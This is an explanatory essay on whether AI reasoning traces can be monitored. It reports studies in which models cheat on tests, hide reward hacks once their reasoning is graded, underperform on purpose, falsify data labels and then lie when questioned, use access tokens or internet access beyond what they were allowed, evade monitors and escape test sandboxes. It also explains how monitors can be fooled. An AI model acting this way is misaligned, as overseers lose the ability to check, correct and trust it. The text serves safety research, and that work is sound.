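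In their example, a university wants to know whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false claims of authority. The hint study supports using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. The university can assume only provisionally that the answers are based on the stated reasoning, because nobody has tested whether editing the reasoning changes the answers. It should not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

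This would stop people from presenting a test of one link as a test of the whole chain. But the label "supported" can still rest on little evidence. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 22 correct verdicts out of 22 are consistent with an error rate of up to about 13%, and reading only the answers worked just as well here. The statement therefore needs to give the number of cases and the result of the simplest alternative beside each label.

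### Three ways to test monitorability

To score a monitor, testers need to know the truth about the behaviour it is meant to detect. They can easily check whether a program passes its tests, but it is hard to establish why a model gave a particular answer. Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations that deal with this difficulty in three ways.

The first type, intervention evaluations, extends the hint test. The researchers run a model many times with and without a change to its input, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model. In one version, the model diagnoses a patient from case notes, and the change is to add the patient's own opinion of what is wrong. The researchers tell the monitor in every case that the addition was there, even when it wasn't, so the monitor can't score well just by detecting that something is missing.

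Even with this design, nobody can be certain which individual answers the change caused. Suppose a model guessing among four options picks a particular one 25% of the time. When given a hint to that option, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The hint caused 80 of every 85 such answers, but the researchers see only the rise from 25% to 85%, so they can be sure only that it caused 60 of every 85, or 71%. They therefore give a monitor the full sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of these answers, which is lenient because a perfect monitor would flag 94%.

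In process evaluations, the researchers use problems with few known methods of reaching the right answer. In one, the model must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from the distance it travels in the laboratory and its average lifetime. Experts listed three methods, each relying on particular results from relativity. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find that method in the reasoning. A wrong answer doesn't rule out a valid method, because the model may have chosen one and made an arithmetic error, so these tests measure only how often the monitor finds a method the model used.

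The third type, outcome-property evaluations, covers behaviour that testers can identify from its results. In one, the model receives a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly. If the program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning.

### The score

Guan and colleagues multiply the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate. The first is the share of runs with the target behaviour that the monitor flags, and the second is the share of runs without it that the monitor doesn't flag.

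| Monitor | True positive rate | True negative rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If a model cheats in one run in a hundred, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Accuracy would also change when a model cheated more or less often, even if its cheating stayed just as easy to spot. The product doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

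For the same reason, a company can't tell from the score what share of its alerts will be right. Suppose the fairly good monitor in the table watches 1,000 runs. If half involve cheating, it raises 450 alerts, of which 400 are right. If only ten involve cheating, it catches eight and raises 99 false alarms, so about 7% of its alerts are right. That may be tolerable where a second check is easy, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the system can have the model try again.

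The intervention tests had a flaw in how Guan and colleagues chose cases. They kept every problem on which the change seemed to have an effect, but with only 30 runs in each condition, chance will often produce an apparent effect. One OpenAI model almost stopped deliberately underperforming during training. The monitor's score for detecting underperformance then seemed to collapse, because it was losing marks for missing behaviour that wasn't there. The researchers now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and score the monitor on the remaining 40%. With this correction, too few problems late in training qualified for them to report a score.

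### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

In almost every setting that Guan and colleagues tested, a monitor did much better when it read the chain of thought, even with nothing else, than when it saw only the model's actions and final answers. A monitor that saw everything usually did best. Evaluating outcomes during use often means watching actions and answers, so this is direct evidence that the reasoning record adds useful information even though it is incomplete.

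*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, supports the same conclusion. Researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more capable model during that model's training. GPT-4o was very effective at detecting reward hacking in programming tasks, and much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. A weaker model can apparently oversee a stronger one if the stronger one writes down what it is doing.

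Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A company can therefore choose to run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. The smaller model is slightly less capable and costs more to run, but it is much easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each size of model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

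Monitors can also learn more by asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it used the hint or did anything "sketchy". This improved detection, particularly for models that had reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw the model's reply but not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming with the user but revealed more in their chains of thought.

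The record was more useful for detecting some behaviors than others. Monitors did very badly at detecting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, when models judged real-life disputes from an online forum. They also did poorly on a set of tasks that the model couldn't complete because its tools were broken or information was missing. Some models said they had completed the task, and their reasoning showed no sign that this was false. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a lie is too simple to need any reasoning.

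All the monitors in these comparisons were OpenAI models, which may find the reasoning of other OpenAI models easier to read. The tests are also partly artificial, and a model that recognises them may reason differently elsewhere. But monitoring the reasoning had a large advantage over monitoring actions alone, and this held for models from several companies, so neither problem is likely to explain all of it.

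### Why hard tasks may require written reasoning

A monitor is more dependable if the model can't do something dangerous without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and UK AISI, explain why models may often need to write about it.

In a transformer, each token passes once through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. A result from the top layers can reach the bottom ones only if the model writes it down as a token, which becomes part of the input for the next step. Suppose a network has 100 layers. Without writing anything, it can carry out a chain of at most about 100 operations, each depending on the one before. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain can be up to 100,000 operations long. For a long enough chain of dependent steps, the model has to use the text as its working memory.

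Korbak and colleagues distinguish this *necessity* to think out loud from a mere *propensity* to do so. Models often write "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, although many such exploits are simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. A monitor can use this habit, but a later model might lose it. The broken-tools lies and METR's clues both fit the distinction. The lies needed no written reasoning and sometimes had none, while the major steps in solving the clues nearly always appeared in writing when the clues were too hard to work out silently.

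The argument from necessity has gaps, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. The architecture forces some information through the text but doesn't guarantee that people can understand it; current models write readable reasoning because they learned from human writing. The text might also include the harmless part of the reasoning and omit the part that matters. Some serious harms also take little thought. Deleting a company's only backup may take one command. As people give agents more authority, more of the dangerous actions will be short.

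The opportunity could also disappear as developers change how they build models. Some are experimenting with architectures that pass long chains of intermediate results along as numbers instead of words, so a model wouldn't need to write out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning could make the reasoning gradually drift from readable English, since rewarding right answers doesn't require the reasoning to be understandable. Limiting its length encourages a model to leave out whatever it doesn't need for the answer, including information a monitor needs.

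So far, the evidence on ordinary outcome training is fairly reassuring. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its largest training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, it rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip midway through the second. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found early gains in models trained on tasks with checkable answers, although very hard tasks produced almost none. Letting models reason at greater length in training sometimes reduced the gains while improving performance. The gains also depended heavily on varied training data that included instruction-following tasks. Developers therefore can't assume that outcome training will keep reasoning monitorable, and they need to keep measuring it.

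### Grading the reasoning

Developers have more direct control over whether they grade the reasoning. When the reward depends only on the answer, training changes the chain of thought only in ways that help to produce good answers. It gives the model no incentive to leave out an intention to cheat, because the reward doesn't penalise stating one. Once a grader also scores the reasoning, the model can score better by behaving differently or just by writing differently. As *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* explains, penalising bad thoughts can remove them from the record without changing the model's behaviour.

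Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), looks back at a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reasoning had been open to grading. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common.

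If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a slight improvement even though the model was cheating more.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This supports Google's view that the grading caused the change, though it is only one comparison between small runs. At the end of the run where the grader could see the reasoning, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks, so the record had lost much but not all of its value.

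*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that, under pressure from training, models learned to conceal their reasoning in some earlier studies but kept it readable in others. Guan and colleagues tested whether their evaluations could detect such damage by training two models with rewards that discouraged informative reasoning. The overall score fell sharply for the model with the broader penalty. The other model's penalty applied to only three topics, and its score fell on just one of the 13 evaluations. The researchers think the effect was small because those topics seldom came up in training. The result shows that an average over many tests can hide damage to the one kind of reasoning an overseer cares about.

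### The accidental grading of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that they had graded chains of thought by mistake. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit that received an early draft of OpenAI's account, describes both cases in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. In parts of OpenAI's training, models that scored other models' work could see the reasoning behind it. This affected 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was exposed in 8% of training episodes.

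OpenAI found its mistake by building a system to detect such grading and running it on past training. The mistake had been hard to see from outside. Redwood Research's earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, had criticised Anthropic and congratulated OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring. Such an error does more harm to a safety case that does rely on it.

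OpenAI argued that the damage was probably small because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and because monitorability, measured with the product score described above, stayed about the same through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

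Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. It makes a large, obvious effect unlikely. A small or narrow effect remains possible, and the reviewer described one that would fit everything OpenAI had published. If the model mentioned a wish to gain power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader gave a lower score only in those attempts, the model might learn over a long training run not to mention the wish. Nothing else about its reasoning would change, so the monitorability score would stay the same.

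The affected attempts would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 in every million. But OpenAI's comparison of graders was too coarse to rule out a 1% difference in scores, because two graders that couldn't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just from differences in their instructions. The size of the training run also matters. OpenAI treats it as a commercial secret, but the reviewer guessed that it might be ten trillion tokens. If grading affected 1.5% of them and changed the scores for 1% of those, the change would affect 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly grading damages reasoning.

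OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning, and several features of the reasoning did not change. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. Redwood's reviewer found this evidence convincing for the features OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. A rare admission of bad aims might take more or less grading to remove than a confident tone, and the reviewer wanted OpenAI to test something closer to such an admission.

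The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, a monitor would probably catch these models planning a complicated attack, because they would need to write the plan down. The greater harm would be that the developer knew less about what kind of model it had made. Developers read chains of thought to find out whether a model has aims they didn't intend, and if it has learned not to mention such aims, they get a false negative. Later models trained on its output could inherit both the aims and the tendency not to mention them.

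The review also warns that accidental grading isn't the only danger. Companies train new models partly on text from old ones, including its faults, and training that rewards polite, harmless answers can also affect the reasoning that precedes them. These influences may matter more than accidentally grading the reasoning in a small share of the attempts. The accidents worried the reviewer more as evidence about the companies. If they can't reliably hide reasoning from graders when they intend to, they may make similar mistakes with systems capable of much more harm.

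### Should developers ever grade reasoning?

These cases show a drawback of the process supervision described earlier. Rewarding sound steps in a chain of thought may improve the reasoning, but it makes the record weaker evidence of what the model would otherwise have thought. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, advises developers, all else equal, to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice".

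Korbak and colleagues are more open to exceptions. If supervising the reasoning made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor, they think a developer might reasonably accept the loss. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model or go back to an earlier version. OpenAI has said it will report monitorability scores for its leading reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy.

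Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether companies should show raw reasoning to users. Users might notice problems that the company missed. But if customers can read all of a model's reasoning, the company has a commercial reason to make that reasoning presentable, and the easiest way to do that is to train on it.

A developer can still supervise process without grading private reasoning. MONA, for example, needs the overseer to judge only the model's actions, not the reasoning behind them. Rewarding actions may indirectly affect the reasoning, but the model gets no direct reward for a clean-looking record.

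### Training for informative reasoning

Developers may also be able to train models to reveal more in their reasoning. The obvious method is to reward a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, but earlier attempts produced small and inconsistent gains, and developers must know in advance which kinds of misbehaviour to look for. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding a model according to how much a reader can learn about its output from its chain of thought, which requires neither a monitor nor a list of bad behaviours.

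The model first writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each with its own output. The algorithm calculates each output's probability after its own chain of thought and its average probability across all the chains. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, adjusted for the length of the output. Suppose there are four chains, and a one-word output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally probable after all four chains, the reward would be ln 1 = 0, because knowing which chain the model wrote would not help a reader predict the output.

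Anwar and colleagues refine the method by capping the reward for the most informative quarter of the chains of thought, so that training concentrates on the others. They also penalise the model if its outputs after a given chain differ too much from those it gave before training. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving words new meanings that no human reader would know.

In one experiment, the researchers trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, and another model rated how complete and readable its reasoning was. After this training, the combined rating on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the new reward recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which neither stage of training included, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the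 reduction.

A harder test used a small programming model that had learned to cheat and to conceal it. The table gives averages over several training runs. A cheating program passes the tests the model can see but fails the hidden ones.

| Model | Programs that cheat | Programs that really work | Cheats the monitor flags | Honest programs it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
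| New reward, no penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New reward with penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The version without the penalty has a higher monitorability score (about 0.44 against 0.36) and lets fewer cheats through (roughly 5 per 100 programs against 17). But it raises about 18 false alarms per 100 programs instead of 3, and far fewer of its programs work. A company that has to investigate every alert might well prefer the version with the penalty. The comparison is rough because the results without the penalty varied a lot between the three runs.

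Cheating fell along with concealment, although neither was part of the reward. Anwar and colleagues explain that a model can become easier to monitor either by revealing what it was already doing or by doing something different, and that their method doesn't favour one over the other. The drop in cheating is welcome, but it makes it harder to tell how well the method recovers evidence. If training replaces a bad behaviour instead of exposing it, developers may never learn that the model behaved that way.

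The reward also measures how much the chain of thought reveals about the output, rather than about the reasons for it. A chain of thought that only stated the coming answer would score well but add nothing for a monitor that can already see the answer. The completeness ratings suggest that the trained models did more than this, as does the finding that more of their reasoning affected the final answer. The programming test can't show whether the reasoning helps a monitor that can also see the program, because its monitor was given only the chain of thought. A more demanding test would give one monitor the program alone and another the program and the reasoning, and measure how many more cheats the second one caught.

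## What follows when a model behaves better but shows less of its reasoning?

A developer can make a model behave better while becoming less able to follow its reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model misbehaved less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in most tests, but that monitors could learn less from what it wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results behind both claims, so we can ask how far good outcomes make up for less visible reasoning.

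### The evidence of better behaviour

OpenAI's largest comparison used 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Researchers had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn for every conversation, with a simulator supplying the responses of files and tools. A monitor graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at that level, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Neither received a flag at level 4.

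In one flagged task, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret access token in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. The difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance, but the counts are so small that the true drop could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Astra also behaved better than Sol in other tests. In simulated workplace software, 3.4% of Astra's runs ended in an unintended outcome such as an unauthorised purchase, compared with 18.8% of Sol's. When the models met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Astra tried to get round it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%.

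Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied a near-final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. In response to some follow-up questions, though, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or did not disclose the falsified labels.

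Astra's behavior improved in many settings, but not in all of them. UK AISI's testers found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. But in 60 of 499 simulated security challenges where the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra went outside the exercise and took malicious actions such as attacking open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access, it did so in only 2 of 500. In the later study by Järviniemi and colleagues, Astra tried to deliver malicious code more often than Sol did, which reversed the ranking of the two models.

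### Why Apollo gave its own result little weight

During Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it was probably in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo had no figure for Sol because it couldn't read Sol's reasoning. A model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Given Astra's awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

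Test awareness could explain the whole difference between Astra and Sol only if Astra recognised almost every test. If Astra never falsified labels when it recognised the test, and otherwise did so as often as Sol (36% of the time), it would have had to recognise 99.5% of the runs as tests to bring its overall rate down to 0.17%. Its reasoning mentions an evaluation in only about half of Apollo's samples. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and this is more likely with a model that can do more without writing. I would therefore be wary of treating how often Astra mentions an evaluation as how often it recognises one.

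Apollo's result is good evidence that Astra falsifies less than Sol in tests like this, but weak evidence about how Astra behaves when it detects no sign of a test.

The same doubt applies to the coding simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the models in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned an evaluation, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags at level 3. Leaving out those tasks helps, but it can't account for any awareness that the models didn't write down.

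### Shorter reasoning and more silent work

OpenAI tested monitorability using the evaluations and score from Guan and colleagues. It used Sol as the monitor and gave it the reasoning alone, the actions and answers alone, or everything. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths when the monitor had the reasoning alone or everything, but higher when it had only the actions and answers. Access to Astra's reasoning still helped the monitor a great deal on average, but less than access to Sol's had.

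Most of the drop occurs because Astra writes much shorter chains of thought than Sol at the medium reasoning setting, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared only longer chains of thought, matched for length, the gap largely closed on three tests, including the one with impossible programming tasks.

The gap persisted on two other tests. In one, the medical test described earlier, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent medical grounds. Yet Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, which is one reason the monitor did better with actions and answers alone. Other gains for that monitor are less welcome. In one test, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation, and in two others the difference came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

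Astra also tended to describe a cheating workaround as normal restructuring of the code, whereas Sol wrote more plainly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but whatever the cause, it leaves a monitor with less evidence.

Astra can write out less of its reasoning partly because it needs less written reasoning to solve problems. UK AISI used competition mathematics to measure how well models do without it. The test finds the difficulty at which a model that must answer immediately is right half the time, expressed as the time a person would need to solve the problem. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and Sol 3.6. UK AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

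Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the lack of such control as reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Six months later, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When asked a history question and told to think about anything else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

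When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions caught nearly all of its sabotage, though OpenAI's own monitoring system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority. Deliberate underperformance was much harder to catch, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't detect it reliably. This gap undermines the kind of reassurance METR gave about other models, which rested mainly on their limited capabilities.

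OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text. If a task needed written reasoning, the reasoning showed.

### The disputed role of the architecture

Press reports suggested that Astra is a "looped transformer", a network that passes its intermediate results through some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. By the layer-counting argument given earlier, a network of 100 layers that runs each layer twice could carry out a chain of up to 200 dependent operations per token instead of 100, so it would need to write less. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports.

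OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in Astra's control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it. It found that this control grew during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and rose together with Astra's ability to work without a written chain of thought. The architectural changes could still have added to that ability, because OpenAI's statement about them covers only control.

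*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater general ability probably doesn't explain all of the no-CoT result. It estimates that ability alone would have brought the result to between five and nine minutes, well short of 30. Other possible causes it discusses include the reported looping and training data that now contains many discussions of how companies monitor chains of thought. But it accepts that Astra uses only a little looping, and cautions that exaggerated claims about it could persuade other companies to abandon readable reasoning too. That worry seems fair, because an extrapolated trend is weak evidence for any particular cause, especially when the test problems may have leaked into training.

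### OpenAI's case for release

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, argues that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that the evidence it could evade monitors came largely from tests where researchers told it to do so. In the system card, OpenAI adds that for a release on this scale, the model's alignment is the main protection and monitoring is an extra layer. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of reasoning and actions to all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

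The company also wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to it.

The main weakness in this case is that some of the evidence of good behaviour came from reading the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes this objection to several parts of the card, including the coding simulation, where OpenAI judged misconduct from the reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the drop in flags may be due to misconduct that OpenAI missed.

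How much this matters depends on the monitor's detection rate. The table shows what the flags would imply for Astra at three detection rates, assuming for illustration that the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misconduct and raised no false alarms.

| Model and detection rate | Flags per 100,000 tasks | Real cases | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, 90% | 135 | 150 | 15 |
| Astra, 90% | 63 | 70 | 7 |
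| Astra, 70% | 63 | 90 | 27 |
| Astra, 42% | 63 | 150 | 87 |

Astra's better record would disappear only if the detection rate for its misconduct fell by more than half, to 42%. But at any rate between 42% and about 81%, Astra would misbehave less than Sol and still leave more misconduct undetected. Nobody knows the true detection rate for these tasks, since measuring it would take an independent way to find the misconduct. This objection largely doesn't apply to the workplace and barrier tests, because they count what the model did.

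The critic also disputes the idea that Astra can evade monitors only on tasks it can do without writing. A task may require written reasoning, but that reasoning need not be incriminating. Someone plotting a revolution could safely use a notebook that the secret police read, as long as it contained only train times and the price of eggs. OpenAI's test with hidden mathematics problems doesn't settle this, because the monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics and the model had to write some. Still, the plotter can keep the plan out of the notebook only if it is simple enough to remember, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much planning Astra can do without writing.

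Others objected to the decision itself. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argued that developers must not make systems harder to scrutinize in exchange for greater capability, because nobody can hold an unmonitorable system to account. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI did report this one in detail, but it is harder to check how much weight the company gave to monitorability when deciding to release the model.

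Over several days in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if the monitoring had been running. Such monitoring will be less useful for models that write out less of their reasoning.

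### Causes and trends

In November, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It measured what models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Better pre-training and some architectural changes increased what models could do without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

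They measured the quality of pre-training by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the forum author draganover (2026) collected evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable without a chain of thought, and called on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their models. A likely reason is that text often states a result without the working, so to predict the number after "the total comes to", a model has to do the sum without writing out the steps.

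If this is right, the loss is hard to avoid. A developer can choose not to grade the reasoning and can reject an architecture that needs fewer words, but no developer wants a model that is worse at predicting text.

UK AISI has reported similar trends across companies. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), it warned that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

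*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that UK AISI now puts Astra's result without chain of thought at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 at most for the models it had tested before. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

Astra's better score for action monitoring in OpenAI's tests doesn't guarantee that watching actions will be enough for other models or tasks. UK AISI had models try to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the least protected environment, it succeeded without an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The testers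 used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. A newer model from an undisclosed developer scored 32%, so the figures don't rise with every release.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

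### What developers disclose

Other companies besides OpenAI have reported a decline. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning remains readable and informative and shows no spontaneous attempt at concealment. These statements are hard to compare because each company mostly uses its own private tests.

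Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly report five indicators. They took 21 candidates from research papers and company documents and scored them for qualities such as how informative they are and how easily an outsider could verify them. The five they chose correspond to conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The last column of the table shows what is known about Astra for each indicator.

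| Indicator | What it shows | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the raw reasoning and basic facts about the architecture | Whether the model still needs written reasoning for complex work | Apollo and UK AISI read raw reasoning in brief tests; OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reported design |
| Naturalness | Whether people can follow the reasoning | Compressed but generally understandable, with more unclear phrases than before |
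| Faithfulness | Whether the reasoning matches the computation | Sometimes gives independent-looking grounds for an answer that something else influenced |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system | Some evasion, mostly when testers asked for it |
| Uplift | How much reading the reasoning adds to watching actions | Still large on average, but smaller than for Sol |

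When several indicators worsen together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. For Astra, that points to the first condition, since the main change is that the model needs to write less. Uplift is harder to interpret by itself because it can fall when the reasoning becomes less informative or when the actions become more transparent, and Astra's results show some of both. Developers should therefore publish the scores with and without the reasoning, not only the difference.

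Davies and Bearman audited the public disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. No company reported all five indicators, but each indicator was reported by at least one company, which suggests that reporting all five is feasible. Because most of the figures come from the developers, Davies and Bearman want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification body, to repeat the audit with deeper access.

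Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will make it embarrassing for companies to let monitorability decline, and will assure each company that its rivals are also giving something up to preserve it. The first case, Astra, is discouraging because OpenAI disclosed the drop, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. They concede that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. Disclosure did, however, give critics and governments something specific to argue about.

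### What could replace written reasoning

OpenAI says that monitoring does not have to depend on the chain of thought, and names two other sources of evidence, activations and confessions. To monitor activations, researchers usually train a small classifier to recognise a particular state in them, such as an intention to deceive. This is an advantage with a model like Astra, because the network still computes when it writes nothing. But the classifier needs labelled examples of the state, which are hard to get for misconduct that nobody has seen yet, whereas a chain of thought can reveal a motive that no one thought to look for. A classifier that works on staged deception may also miss real deception, and testers have few real cases to check it on.

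A confession is a separate report that a model writes about whether it broke any rules. Confessions are easy to produce, and a person can read them. But a model that conceals a violation in its work may also leave it out of the confession. Astra sometimes repeated a false claim when Apollo asked follow-up questions about it, which is a reason for caution. Confessions are probably better at revealing careless shortcuts than deliberate deception.

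OpenAI also mentions combining several methods, which makes sense if they fail for different reasons. A model that writes nothing incriminating might still have revealing activations, and one that gives a false confession might still leave a suspicious log of actions. But the methods could also fail together. Deliberate underperformance leaves no suspicious action, needs little written reasoning and gives the model a motive to lie about it, so detecting it would depend mostly on activations. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI currently relies on chains of thought and uses no other method that looks inside the model, though it is investing more in such methods.

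The remaining option is to make models write more informative reasoning. Anwar and colleagues also tried their reward on models whose reasoning had not been degraded, and found that both chain-of-thought monitors and classifiers that read activations became better at predicting unsafe responses. This encouraging result suggests that the two kinds of monitoring can improve together. But the reward has not yet been tested on a model with Astra's ability to work without writing out its reasoning. That would be a harder test, because such a model could write a fuller account of its answer without needing that account to reach it.

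## When can a proof or a discovery stand without the reasoning that found it?

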